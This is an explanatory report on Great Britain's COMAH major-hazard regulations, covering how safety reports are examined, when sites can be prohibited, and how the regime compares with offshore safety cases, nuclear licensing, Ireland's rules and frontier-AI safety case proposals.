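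Under the regulations, the operator of a new site must send its report "a reasonable period" before it wants to start, and the authority must respond within "a reasonable period" of receiving it. The regulations do not fix the length of either period, and the authority's silence never counts as a reply.

According to HSE's 2015 guide, the authority aims to send its conclusions within 12 months for a new report and within four months for a revised one, or six if the changes are more significant. These are performance standards rather than legal limits. They appear to be current, since HSE still lists the guide among its guidance for operators.

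HSE originally expected shorter periods. In 1998, Britton thought the authority would probably want at least three months for a pre-construction report, unless the operator had talked to it beforehand, and up to six months for a pre-operation report. The teams in the trial took three months to send their conclusions. The published standard for a new report is twelve months, twice the longest period in Britton's paper.

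The following timeline for a new plant assumes that each examination takes the full 12 months and that construction takes two years.

| Month | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The operator sends the pre-construction report |
| 12 | The authority sends its conclusions, and construction may start |
| 24 | The operator sends the pre-operation report while building continues |
| 36 | Construction ends, the authority sends its conclusions, and dangerous substances may arrive |

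The examinations take 24 months in total but delay the plant by only 12, because the authority examines the pre-operation report during construction. If the operator waited until the plant was complete to send that report, the plant could stand idle for a year. The drawback of sending it early is that it describes equipment not yet installed or tested.

The operator divides the information between the pre-construction and pre-operation reports. According to Britton, the pre-construction report should explain why the operator chose the process and design, which accidents could happen, and what measures the operator plans to take. If the operator has not settled the details, it can give the principles it will follow. It must also show that it can control the quality of design, purchasing and construction. The pre-operation report can leave out anything the operator has already sent that is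 still valid.

The authority's questions are most useful before construction, when the operator can still change the layout on the drawing. If an assessor first asks a year later why the LPG vessels are so close to the control room, the operator might have to move several hundred tonnes of steel.

### Whether delay amounts to approval

The authority cannot refuse approval, but it can ask further questions, and the operator of a new site must wait until the authority has finished before proceeding. This gives assessors some power to insist on changes.

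Suppose a company has borrowed £100 million at 6% a year to build a plant. Every month of delay costs it £500,000 in interest. An assessor asks why it has not covered its LPG vessels with a mound of earth, which would also cost £500,000. The company may have a good argument that the mound is not reasonably practicable, but if making it would delay HSE's conclusions by more than a month, agreeing to the mound would be cheaper. A long argument would also add to the company's fees, because HSE charges operators for the time spent assessing any extra information it has asked for.

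The pressure is weaker before construction, when the company has spent and borrowed less, and greatest when the plant is finished and the company is waiting for what is effectively permission.

Delay is also harder to challenge than a formal decision. An operator can appeal to an employment tribunal against an improvement notice, but there is no notice to appeal against while the authority is still asking questions. HSE's guide says an operator can also dispute a regulatory decision by raising it first with the local inspector, then with a manager from a different region, and then with HSE's Independent Regulatory Challenge Panel. This is of limited help if the authority has not decided yet. In principle, the operator could ask a court to make the authority carry out its duty under regulation 22, but few companies would want to sue a regulator that will inspect them for decades.

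Regulators can also come to treat an examination as an approval. Ireland's COMAH regulations of 2015 implement the same European directive. Under the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), a report that meets the criteria can be "accepted" and a seriously deficient one may be "rejected", in which case the operator must write a new one. Regulation 22 in Great Britain uses neither word. But an inspector who thinks in terms of acceptance and rejection will probably find it natural to hold back the letter until the report is good enough to accept.

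Even so, withholding conclusions is a poor substitute for a power of approval. Under Britton's procedure, assessors ask for information so that they can reach a conclusion, which may be that the case is weak. Once they know enough to conclude that, the law requires the authority to tell the operator within a reasonable period. In the example, assessors may ask why there is no mound, but they may not withhold the letter until the company builds one. A company that is confident of its case and able to wait should eventually get an answer, even if it is unfavourable.

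The pressure also disappears once a site is running. A refinery's operator loses nothing if the letter about its five-yearly revision is late, and may even welcome the delay. The authority therefore has something close to a temporary veto over new sites, but has to rely on inspection and its formal enforcement powers for changes at existing ones.

### Reviews and revised reports

Regulation 10 requires an operator to review its safety report at least every five years and to revise it where necessary. It must do so earlier in any of these circumstances:

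- a major accident has happened at the site;
- new facts or technical knowledge about safety justify a review, including lessons from accidents and near misses;
- knowledge about how to assess hazards has developed enough to justify one;
- the operator plans a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards;
- the operator has changed its safety management system in a way that could have significant consequences for preventing major accidents or limiting the harm.

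The operator must send any revision to the authority without delay or, for a planned modification, before making it. If the operator reviews the report and finds nothing to revise, it must tell the authority in writing. According to *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* (Beals, 2004), the 1999 regulations required this notice only for five-yearly reviews. When anything else triggered a review, the authority could not distinguish operators that had reviewed their reports and found nothing to revise from those that had not reviewed them.

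Beals, an HSE inspector, was writing when the first COMAH reports were nearly five years old. The law required operators to review their reports every five years and revise only what needed changing, but many believed they had to resubmit the whole report. HSE wanted operators to review the report whenever something important changed, with the five-yearly review as a backstop. If an operator did this properly, the five-yearly review would be fairly light work.

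The backstop is still useful because small changes add up. Over five years, the depot might switch to a different type of hose, move the tanker bay closer to the storage vessels and lose its most experienced supervisor. Each change alone might not justify a review, but together they could make a burst hose more likely and its consequences worse.

By 2004, the authority had received far fewer revisions prompted by change than it had expected. Beals doubted that operators had stopped reviewing their risk assessments, and suggested that they had been too busy with their first reports to submit revisions based on those reviews. If he was right, operators had an up-to-date understanding of their risks, but the authority was relying on old descriptions of them.

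The published timetable for a five-yearly revision is as follows.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| At least six months before the due date | The inspector and the operator hold a "pre-receipt meeting" to discuss the changes and any corrections still outstanding |
| Due date | The operator sends the revised report |
| Within four months, or six for more significant changes | The authority sends its conclusions |
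| Within six to nine months of the authority's review | Inspectors make their first post-assessment visit |
| Within five years of sending the report | The operator reviews it again |

HSE recommends that the operator include a short explanation of what has changed and why it matters. HSE also aims to minimise the time inspectors spend reading reports in the office, so that they can spend more time checking whether the site matches the description.

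This preference goes back at least to Beals, who found that some early assessments had taken longer than expected. The authority had begun to shorten them by agreeing a "revision plan", under which the operator would correct parts of its report later. This is sensible for a running plant, because the hazard is present whether or not the report is complete. It would be harder to justify for a new plant, because the authority would give up its chance to settle the question before any dangerous substance arrived.

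## Prohibition, inspection and enforcement

An operator can keep a plant running without waiting for the authority's conclusions, so the authority needs other ways to make the operator act. The strongest is prohibition, which stops all or part of a site from operating. Inspectors normally start with milder steps, such as telling the operator what to fix.

### When the authority must prohibit operation

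Regulation 23(1) of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires the competent authority to prohibit operation if the operator's measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences are "seriously deficient". The phrase comes from Seveso III, formally *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). Neither the directive nor the regulations define it, so the authority has to judge each case.

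The test covers measures that limit harm as well as those that prevent accidents. The fuel depot could therefore fail it, even with sound storage vessels, if it had no working water supply for fighting a fire. The authority can prohibit operation of all or part of the site without waiting for a leak or explosion. If only the LPG vessels are deficient, the depot can continue selling petrol.

Once the authority finds a serious deficiency, it must stop the site from operating, even if closure would put people out of work. In practice this still leaves room for judgement, because officials decide whether a deficiency is serious. The authority also commits no offence under COMAH if it fails to act, although a neighbour who thought it was ignoring a dangerous site could ask a court to review its decision.

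Paragraph (2) lets the authority choose whether to prohibit operation if the operator has not submitted a notification, report or other required information on time.

Under paragraph (3), a prohibition notice must give reasons and state when it takes effect, and the authority can withdraw it in writing. Choosing the date is useful because an abrupt shutdown can itself be dangerous at some plants.

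Under paragraph (4), when the authority decides whether measures are seriously deficient, it must take into account any serious failure to carry out actions it required after an earlier inspection. Suppose inspectors told the depot in January to repair its emergency valve, and by December the depot had not done so. In January the authority might have tolerated the fault for a few weeks while the depot waited for a part. After eleven months, the same fault is also evidence that the managers do not fix things. The missed repair does not automatically make the measures seriously deficient.

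The authority needs evidence before it acts. Under the procedure Britton described in 1998, assessors who suspected a serious deficiency had to obtain first-hand evidence, check the facts with the operator and get a line manager's agreement before serving a notice. HSE and the environment agency also have to agree, unless one of them sees a significant or imminent danger. A genuine serious deficiency would presumably qualify for that exception.

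### Poor reports about safe sites

The test in paragraph (1) concerns the measures at the site, so a badly written safety report is not enough to close a plant, though the report also affects how the authority responds.

| Measures at the site | Safety report | Authority's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate | Late or missing | May prohibit operation |
| Adequate | On time but unconvincing | Asks for more information or serves an improvement notice |
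| Minor faults | Convincing overall | Adds the faults to its inspection plan |
| Seriously deficient | Any | Must prohibit operation |

An operator that sends nothing therefore risks closure more directly than one that sends a poor report. But an operator that sent a badly incomplete report on time would still be at risk. The power in paragraph (2) extends to "other information required by these Regulations", and a report without accident scenarios would lack information that Schedule 3 requires. The authority could argue that the operator had missed the deadline for that information, although the regulations do not specify how much must be missing before the power applies.

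A poor report may leave the authority unable to tell whether the site is safe. An operator breaches regulation 5 if it fails to demonstrate that its site is safe, but this failure does not prove that its safety measures are seriously deficient. An inspector has to visit the site to find out. An existing site can normally keep running in the meantime, which leaves its neighbours at risk if the plant is dangerous.

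### Inspection and required actions

Regulation 25 requires the authority to run a system of inspections that does not depend on receiving a report. Inspectors must examine a site's technical, organisational and management systems in a planned way. They check whether the operator can show that it has taken appropriate measures, and whether the safety report matches the conditions they find.

The authority must have an inspection plan that covers every COMAH site, including lower-tier ones. When it decides how often to visit, it must consider the harm an accident could do and the operator's record of compliance. According to HSE's guide for operators, inspectors score each site's performance on selected topics, such as ageing equipment and emergency planning, and visit poor performers more often. The authority charges for its time, so operators that perform well pay less.

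Operators usually know when inspectors are coming. HSE aims to send them a draft inspection programme for the year by the end of January and a final one by the end of March, listing the topics and the expected time. Advance notice lets the operator have the right engineers and records ready. It also gives a careless operator time to tidy up, although larger defects, such as the lack of a second power supply, would be hard to fix before the visit. Outside the programme, the authority must investigate serious complaints, serious accidents and near misses, and significant breaches of the regulations as soon as possible.

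Inspections cover only a sample of the safety measures. An inspection that checks only the depot's hoses and finds nothing wrong does not show whether its sprays work. HSE reminds operators that they remain responsible for everything the inspectors did not check.

The visit ends with a feedback session, where the operator can dispute the findings before the inspector writes them up. The authority then has four months by law to send its conclusions and list the necessary actions, but HSE aims to send a report within four weeks. The operator has another four weeks to reply in writing with its plans.

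HSE's reports contain actions, which correct breaches of the law, and recommendations, which go beyond the legal minimum. Inspectors check that the operator has completed the actions but do not follow up the recommendations. The depot's operator could lawfully decline a recommendation to cover the LPG vessels with earth. If the report listed this work as an action, the operator would have to do it, show that another solution was adequate, or challenge the finding.

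The authority must take reasonable steps to ensure that the operator completes the actions within a reasonable time. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. HSE warns that it will "most probably" take enforcement action against an operator that does not comply.

### Notices and appeals

An improvement notice is the usual next step. Officers of the environment agencies can serve one for a COMAH breach, even if they are not inspectors under the 1974 Act.

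An HSE inspector can also use an ordinary prohibition notice under section 22 of that Act. According to HSE's *Types of notice*, the inspector must believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. If she saw a split hose, she could stop a single tanker delivery without deciding whether the depot's measures as a whole were seriously deficient. This notice would not cover a leak that threatened only fish in a nearby river, whereas regulation 23 also covers major accidents that endanger the environment.

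| | Improvement notice | Section 22 prohibition notice | Regulation 23 prohibition notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | A breach of the law | A risk of serious personal injury | Seriously deficient measures, or a late document |
| Is service compulsory? | No | No | Yes for serious deficiency, no for a late document |
| Effect of an appeal | Suspends the notice | Notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it | Notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it |

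The operator can appeal against any of these notices to an employment tribunal, normally within 21 days. The tribunal can uphold the notice, change it or cancel it.

An appeal suspends an improvement notice, which delays a repair by a few months if the notice was justified. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the operator persuades the tribunal to suspend it, because people may die before the hearing if a justified notice is suspended. The disadvantage is that an operator with a good case may lose months of income from a plant that was safe all along.

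The tribunal can consider evidence that the inspector did not have. In 2013, inspectors served a section 22 notice on Chevron because stairways on its North Sea platform looked dangerously corroded. Chevron later had the metal tested, and nearly all of it was strong enough. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that a tribunal could use those results, because they showed the true condition of the stairways when the inspectors served the notice. Regulation 23 applies the same appeal provisions, so an operator accused of serious deficiency should also be able to rely on later test results. It could not win an appeal just by showing that it had repaired the plant after receiving the notice, but it could ask the authority to withdraw the notice.

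The authority may charge the operator COMAH fees for enforcement work, but not for an appeal once the operator has lodged it, or for a prosecution in England and Wales once a magistrates' court has issued a summons.

### Offences and penalties

Breaching COMAH is a crime under section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The Environment Agency's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026, lists a warning, a formal caution and prosecution as the standard responses. HSE may also take action against individuals at the site. In Scotland, only the procurator fiscal, the public prosecutor, can prosecute.

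Regulation 27, *Enforcement and penalties*, sets the maximum sentences. A person convicted in a higher court can receive up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. In the lower courts, the maximum prison term is three months in England and Wales and twelve months in Scotland.

Many sites also hold environmental permits, so one spill may break two sets of rules. The Environment Agency advises its officers to use COMAH for major accidents. It warns that a court may see a second charge under permitting law as duplication. It allows the second charge if the court needs it to sentence for the full extent of what happened.

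### Who bears the burden of proof

In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case beyond reasonable doubt. Section 40 of the 1974 Act reverses the burden of proof for duties that the law limits to what is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable", and for duties to use the best practicable means. The accused only has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, however. The Court of Appeal upheld this in *R v Davies* in 2002, partly because an employer should know what it could have done at its own workplace.

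Regulation 27 applies sections 33 to 42 of the Act, including section 40, to COMAH. But the duty in regulation 5 to take "all measures necessary" uses none of the phrases in section 40. The legislation does not expressly settle whether section 40 applies to that duty, and there are three possible readings.

A prosecutor could argue that section 40 applies because HSE judges "all measures necessary" by the ALARP standard where people are at risk. If the duty means the same as one worded "so far as is reasonably practicable", the burden of proof should arguably be the same, so the operator would have to prove that a further measure was not reasonably practicable.

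The operator could accept HSE's interpretation of the duty but argue that section 40 does not apply. If that argument succeeded, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the missing measure was reasonably practicable and therefore necessary.

A court could also reject HSE's interpretation and read "necessary" without any allowance for cost, which would make COMAH much stricter than HSE claims. Section 40 would then be irrelevant, so the prosecution would have to prove that the measure was necessary, but the operator could not defend itself by showing that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

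The wording favours the view that section 40 does not apply to regulation 5. Section 40 lists the kinds of duty it covers, and courts are generally reluctant to make an accused person prove their innocence unless the legislation clearly requires it. HSE's guidance can explain how HSE will enforce a duty, but it cannot add to an Act of Parliament.

Prosecutors can often avoid the question by bringing charges under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, which protect employees and other people. Those sections do contain "so far as is reasonably practicable", so section 40 will apply. These charges are available if a fault at the depot puts drivers or neighbours at risk, but they are less help if the fault harms only a river.

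### How often the authority prohibits operation

Prohibition notices under regulation 23 are public. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* bring them, along with improvement notices for COMAH breaches, under the Environment and Safety Information Act 1988, which provides for public registers of safety notices. The regulations do not require the authority to publish an annual total. A count of prohibitions since 1999 would have to include notices under regulation 18 of the older COMAH regulations, which contained the power until June 2015.

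COMAH prohibitions are likely to be rare because the authority needs first-hand evidence of a serious deficiency and both its partners normally have to agree. An inspector who finds an immediate danger to people can use a section 22 notice instead. An operator that expects a prohibition may also shut the plant voluntarily to avoid having a notice on the register.

The number of regulation 23 notices is a poor measure of how strict the authority is. A low count could mean that sites are well run, that inspectors get faults fixed earlier, or that officials are reluctant to close a large employer. To tell these explanations apart, one would also need to know how many required actions operators had left overdue.

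### One fault from inspection to court

Suppose the depot's safety report lists separate power supplies for the emergency valve and water sprays, but an inspector traces the cables and finds that both run to the same switchboard. The figures that follow are invented.

**Inspection.** The operator must be able to demonstrate that it has taken appropriate measures, and it cannot rely on the safety report to do so because the report is wrong. The inspector sends a letter requiring the operator to give the sprays a separate supply within six months.

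Six months later the operator has done nothing, so the inspector serves an improvement notice for a breach of regulation 5. The operator appeals, which suspends the notice. At the tribunal, the authority would normally have to establish the fault and explain why it is a breach. The operator argues that the £600,000 cost of a separate supply would be grossly disproportionate.

The shared supply makes a fireball that would kill 20 people likely about once in 4,000 years, compared with once in 10,000 years with separate supplies. Over 20 years, separating them would avoid 0.06 expected deaths:

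20 deaths × (0.00025 − 0.0001) a year × 20 years = 0.06

If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £120,000. If the tribunal multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10, the operator should be willing to spend up to £1.2 million, so it must pay for the new supply. With a factor of 3, the limit is £360,000 and the operator wins. But if a recognised code requires separate supplies, the authority can rely on the code instead of this calculation. Suppose such a code exists and the tribunal upholds the notice but extends the deadline.

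**Prohibition.** Before that deadline, a test shows that the valve no longer closes even when it has power. If a hose bursts and the gas catches fire, only the sprays can now prevent a fireball. A hose bursts once in 100 years, the gas catches fire half the time, and the sprays fail in at least one fire in ten, so the operator can expect a fireball at least once in 2,000 years. That frequency reaches the rough limit of tolerability that HSE's benchmark implies for an accident that kills 20 people.

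The authority can use the calculation, the failed valve and the ignored letter together to support a finding of serious deficiency, although the limit is not the legal test. If it makes that finding, it must prohibit operation of the LPG vessels. The operator can appeal, but the vessels stay out of use unless the tribunal suspends the notice. To win, the operator would need evidence that the measures were not seriously deficient when the authority served the notice, such as proof that the valve test was faulty.

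The prosecutor charges the operator with failing to take all measures necessary, because it did not separate the power supplies. Both sides agree on the facts, but their experts disagree about whether the £600,000 cost was grossly disproportionate, and the jury finds them equally convincing. The jury should convict if section 40 applies, because the operator has not proved its defence. If section 40 does not apply and "necessary" means ALARP, the jury should acquit, because the prosecution has not proved its case.

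The burden of proof would matter much less if the operator had secretly refilled the LPG vessels while the prohibition was in force. Regulation 23(5) requires the operator to comply with the notice and does not limit that duty to what is reasonably practicable. The prosecution would only have to prove that the notice was in force and that the operator had disobeyed it.

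## How COMAH differs from a licence, an accepted safety case and a general duty

Inspectors and prosecutors could have used many of the same tools against the depot under the 1974 Act alone. COMAH also requires the operator of a new plant to send the regulator a safety report and wait for a reply before opening. Offshore safety cases and nuclear site licences go further, because the operator may not start until the regulator agrees.

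The table shows how each regime treats a new operation. The offshore column follows *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* as they came into force in July 2015. The last column covers licences from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

| | General duties under the 1974 Act | COMAH, new upper-tier site | Offshore safety case | Nuclear site licence |
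| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May the activity start without a decision? | Yes | No, the operator must first receive the conclusions | No, the regulator must first accept the case | No, ONR must first grant the licence |
| What if the regulator is silent? | The activity may start | It may not start | It may not start | It may not start |
| What if the regulator is unconvinced? | It may start unless an inspector prohibits it | It may start unless the authority prohibits it | It may not start | It may not start |
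| Who must show what before the start? | The employer need not send the regulator a safety argument | The operator must demonstrate that it has taken the necessary measures | The operator must demonstrate that it has identified the hazards and can control them | The applicant must satisfy ONR about the safety case, the site and its own ability to comply |
| Can the regulator attach conditions? | No | No | Not as such, but the operator must follow the accepted case | Yes |
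| What does the decision imply about safety? | There is no decision | The authority has examined the report but may not agree with it | The regulator considers the case adequate | ONR is satisfied with the case, the site and the applicant |

### Silence and doubt

Under COMAH, a new site cannot start operating until the authority replies to its safety report, but it can start after an unfavourable reply unless the authority prohibits operation. An oil platform or a nuclear power station cannot start if the regulator has not replied or has replied that it has doubts. Under the general duty, a business such as a bakery can open in either case.

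The offshore regulations work the opposite way for drilling. A company must notify the regulator at least 21 days before drilling a well, or ten days before some smaller jobs on existing wells. It can then start without a reply, unless the regulator objects. A regulator with a backlog could therefore miss a dangerous well, whereas under COMAH a backlog delays the operator.

The offshore regime also does not require acceptance at the design stage. The operator of a planned production platform sends the regulator a design notification, and the regulator replies with comments or a statement that it has none. The operator must take any comments into account in its safety case, which it sends at least six months before operation and which the regulator then decides whether to accept. Under COMAH, by contrast, the operator of a new site must wait for the regulator's conclusions before starting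 construction and again before starting operation.

### When the examiner is unconvinced

The four regimes differ most when an assessor doubts the operator's argument but cannot show that the plant is dangerous. Suppose a company has built a new LPG depot and claims in its pre-operation report that water sprays will keep the storage vessels cool in any likely fire. The assessor notices that the calculation assumes a light wind, and suspects that a stronger one would blow the water off the vessels. The company stands by its figures, and the assessor still doubts them but has no evidence that the sprays would fail.

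If the depot needed an accepted safety case, it would stay shut. The offshore regulations let the regulator ask for more information and require the operator to make any necessary changes to the case before acceptance. The company would probably test the sprays in a strong wind or buy larger pumps. The depot would also stay shut if it needed a licence because, according to ONR's *New site licensing*, ONR must be satisfied with the safety case before it can grant one.

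Under COMAH the authority would tell the company in writing that the report does not demonstrate that the sprays are adequate. The company could then bring in the gas. The assessor's colleagues could inspect the depot, ask for a test and serve an improvement notice, but an appeal would suspend the notice and the depot could keep running until the tribunal decided. The authority could keep the depot shut only if it found the measures seriously deficient, and a doubtful calculation is unlikely to be enough for that finding.

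Even the offshore regulator's power to prohibit operation has a lower threshold than the equivalent power under COMAH. The offshore regulator can use it if it thinks the measures proposed in a safety case are "insufficient" to meet the legal requirements, whereas *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require a serious deficiency. A slight shortfall that could keep a platform out of use would therefore not stop a chemical site from opening.

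If an examiner has unresolved doubts about a plant's safety, the plant stands idle under an acceptance regime and the operator bears the cost. COMAH can let the plant run in the meantime, which exposes its neighbours to the risk. Which approach is better depends on how often the examiner's doubts are right, how bad the accident would be and how quickly inspectors would find the fault after opening.

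Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 new plants have unconvincing reports. Ninety are safe, but their reports explain this badly. Each of the other ten has a fault that creates a one in 500 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people. An approval regime keeps all 100 shut for six months while the operators improve their cases and correct any faults. If each month of delay costs a plant £500,000, the total is £300 million.

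Under COMAH all 100 open at once. If inspectors find and correct the ten faults within the same six months, the expected number of deaths in the meantime is:

10 plants × 0.5 years × 1/500 × 20 deaths = 0.2

With the values used earlier, £2 million for preventing a death and a disproportion factor of 10, avoiding this loss justifies spending £4 million, far less than the delay costs. But if inspectors never find the faults and the plants run for 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 8 and the justified spending rises to £160 million. If each accident would kill 2,000 people instead of 20, avoiding the expected deaths from even the six-month gap justifies spending £400 million, and approval becomes the better choice.

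The calculation leaves out injuries and property damage. It also leaves out an advantage of approval, which is that a company has a strong reason to write a convincing report the first time if it knows the regulator can refuse, so there might be fewer than 100 doubtful cases. But it shows why a regulator might reasonably use COMAH for accidents that could kill dozens and insist on approval for those that could kill thousands.

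### Conditions and later changes

ONR attaches conditions to a nuclear site licence, and these still apply after the site opens. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) describes operators asking for permission to start, continue, modify or stop particular activities. ONR can therefore return to a doubtful point at several stages, rather than settling everything when it grants the licence.

The offshore regulations achieve something similar by making the operator's own commitments binding. An operator commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures in its current safety case that may affect people's health and safety or the environment. It has a defence if following the procedure would have been against the interests of people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. If a platform's accepted case says that staff test every hose once a year and they skip a test, a prosecutor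 can rely on the failure to follow the case. COMAH has no general rule of this kind, so at the depot the prosecutor would have to show that skipping the test breached another duty, such as the duty to take all measures necessary.

An offshore operator that makes a material change to its installation must revise its safety case, and the revision does not take effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also direct an operator to revise the case, giving reasons and at least 28 days to respond. If the regulator does not accept the revision, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. The COMAH authority has no such power over a five-yearly revision that it finds unconvincing. The actions it lists after an inspection work partly like licence conditions, but they cannot add new requirements.

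Before offshore operators submit a safety case, they must also have an independent verifier examine the parts of the installation that could cause a major accident or are meant to prevent one. The operator must consider any reservations the verifier has before declaring those parts suitable. The offshore regulator therefore does not have to find every technical fault itself. COMAH does not require independent verification, although an operator can choose to hire a verifier.

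### What a favourable decision means

An accepted safety case or a licence means more than a set of COMAH conclusions, but it does not guarantee safety. ONR's procedure describes a "targeted risk-informed sampling approach", in which inspectors select evidence according to the risk. They then judge the adequacy of the operator's claim that its proposal is safe, and colleagues challenge that judgement before ONR issues a decision. A licensing regulator can therefore overlook a fault, as a COMAH assessor can, because neither examines everything.

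The operator keeps its legal duties in all four regimes. If an offshore operator were charged with running a dangerous platform, the regulator's acceptance of its safety case would not be a defence on its own, although a court might take it into account.

Approving a safety case puts pressure on the regulator. If the platform later explodes, the public will ask why the regulator accepted the case. Expecting that question gives officials a reason to be thorough, but also to ask for one more study when the case is already good enough. A COMAH assessor is under less of this pressure because she does not approve the site, although she would still have to explain why she had missed a serious deficiency.

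The offshore regime took on that responsibility after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and HSE describes his central recommendation as a requirement for the operator or owner of every installation to submit a safety case for acceptance.

### Whether COMAH is a permissioning regime

Official descriptions of COMAH are inconsistent. HSE's web page on permissioning, last updated in June 2025, includes COMAH safety reports but defines permissioning as requiring consent, a licence or an accepted safety case. A COMAH site needs none of these from the competent authority, and Britton made clear in 1998 that acceptance was not required.

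The likely explanation is that officials in the early 2000s were grouping regimes by the documents that operators of dangerous sites had to prepare, and COMAH fits that group. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, drafted a policy on permissioning at the time. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the policy would cover new regimes featuring "safety cases or safety reports and licensing". The regimes also share methods. Britton wrote that the team behind the COMAH assessment procedure had learned from offshore safety cases and nuclear licensing.

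ONR is also inconsistent about what it calls permissioning. It lists COMAH among the laws that allow for it, but says that the nuclear safeguards regulations, which require operators to account for nuclear material, do not create a permissioning regime. Yet those regulations are closer to a system of permission than the COMAH safety report is, because ONR may approve an operator's plan, and the operator then needs ONR's written consent to change it.

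The hold point partly supports HSE's label, because the operator of a new site must receive a reply from the authority before it can start. But the reply does not have to be favourable, so COMAH is not a permissioning regime by HSE's own definition.

The confusion also appears in writing about AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, nuclear power and rail among the industries that use safety cases. It states that in these industries a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. This is a fair description of nuclear licensing. It is wrong for onshore sites in Great Britain, where the COMAH authority neither approves the report nor grants a licence. It does not quite fit offshore platforms either, because the regulator's acceptance of the safety case itself allows the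 platform to operate, and the licence to extract petroleum is separate.

The error obscures COMAH's position between approval and a lighter arrangement that Buhl and colleagues also describe. In the lighter arrangement, developers send safety cases to a regulator that has no formal power to penalise them or restrict deployment. The COMAH authority, by contrast, can delay a new site and close a seriously deficient one.

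### The consent that a site still needs

A planning authority can stop a chemical site from opening, even though the COMAH authority cannot refuse it a licence. In England, anyone who wants to keep dangerous substances above set quantities must first obtain hazardous substances consent, usually from the local council. The government's planning guidance, *Hazardous substances* (2014), explains that this requirement covers every site within the scope of the Seveso III directive, which includes lower-tier sites.

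The council decides whether the risk that remains after safety measures is tolerable for the community. It must consult the COMAH authority, which advises on how severe that risk is. The council could refuse consent if the new depot were next to a school, even if every assessor thought highly of the sprays. It could also grant consent with conditions, for example on how the operator stores the LPG.

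The COMAH authority has a more direct role in minor changes to a site that already has consent. The operator can change the type or quantity of the substances it holds without a new consent if the authority confirms in writing that the change is minor. The change must not alter the site's tier or the surrounding zones where planners seek safety advice about new buildings.

Because a site also needs consent from the council, Great Britain never relied on safety reports alone to decide whether a dangerous site should exist. Consent does not help an examiner who is unconvinced by a safety report, though, because the council may have granted it long before the company finished its spray calculation, and a critical letter from the COMAH authority does not cancel it. Anyone who copied COMAH without the planning system would still leave out the only stage at which an official can refuse a new site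 because the remaining risk is too high for its surroundings.

### The Irish version

Ireland implements the same directive, but its rule is much closer to acceptance. According to the Health and Safety Authority, an operator may not start construction or operation, or increase its stock to the upper tier, until the authority has issued a "positive conclusion and permission".

The Irish procedure also sets deadlines. The authority has four months to reach its first conclusions. If the report has gaps, the operator normally gets one month and a single opportunity to fill them, and the authority then has two months to decide. An operator should therefore know within about seven months whether the authority has accepted its report. HSE aims to reach its conclusions on a new report within 12 months. A power to refuse therefore does not have to make the examination slower, although Ireland also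 has far fewer sites.

Irish inspectors distinguish a poor report from a dangerous site. They can reject a report for a "serious deficiency of demonstration" from the document alone, but they must carry out an inspection to assess a serious deficiency in the safety measures. In Ireland, the assessor who doubted the sprays could therefore reject the report and keep the new depot shut without showing that the sprays would fail. If this practice is compatible with the directive, European law did not require Great Britain's weaker rule.

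### What prior approval costs

England's regime for tall buildings is a recent example of how approval can go wrong. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator, originally within HSE. Since October 2023, developers have needed the regulator's approval before they start building a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high ("gateway two"), and again before people move in ("gateway three").

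The target for a gateway two decision on a new building is 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions commonly took more than twice as long. Many developers had sent applications that were incomplete or did not explain how their designs met the building regulations. The regulator also had to assemble a team for each application, and building inspectors and fire engineers were scarce. In June 2025 the government announced a fast-track process, new leadership and more in-house staff. In January 2026 it moved the regulator out of HSE into a separate body.

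Only some of that delay is an argument against requiring approval. COMAH also makes the operator of a new site wait for a reply, so a shortage of assessors would delay chemical plants too. But once the regulator has replied, a chemical company can open even if the letter is unfavourable, whereas a building developer whose application fails has to correct it and apply again, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

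Nuclear regulation has drawn similar complaints. In its interim report of August 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed complex and bureaucratic regulation for "huge delays and ballooning costs, often for marginal benefit". This criticism covers the whole regulatory system, so it does not show how much of the cost comes from licensing. But the safety case is part of the problem. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* reports that the review recommended simpler safety cases that licensees could use, and earlier discussions between licensees and regulators. It adds that safety cases would still have to be detailed and technical enough to satisfy ONR. Applicants will usually find it safer to write too much than too little, because they cannot start until the regulator is satisfied.

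## What the regime's record shows

### The first round of reports

By February 2002 operators had sent in all the COMAH safety reports that were then due. The competent authority returned up to 30% of them for further work, according to Britton (2003). More than 350 sites were in the upper tier by then, so roughly 100 operators may have had to improve their reports.

Many of the operators were new to writing safety reports, because COMAH had brought more than 100 extra sites into the upper tier, including whisky warehouses, explosives sites and steelworks. Every operator also had to give more attention to environmental harm, and many found the official guidance on environmental accidents difficult to use. But Britton thought the main difficulty was the duty to demonstrate. Reports failed mainly because they did not link safety measures to particular accidents, gave too little information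 about the measures, or made an incomplete argument that did not show how the operator had chosen and prioritised them.

According to Britton, a returned report meant that the operator had not made a case that its site was safe or shown that it could do no more to prevent an accident. Britton warned that it did not mean the site was unsafe.

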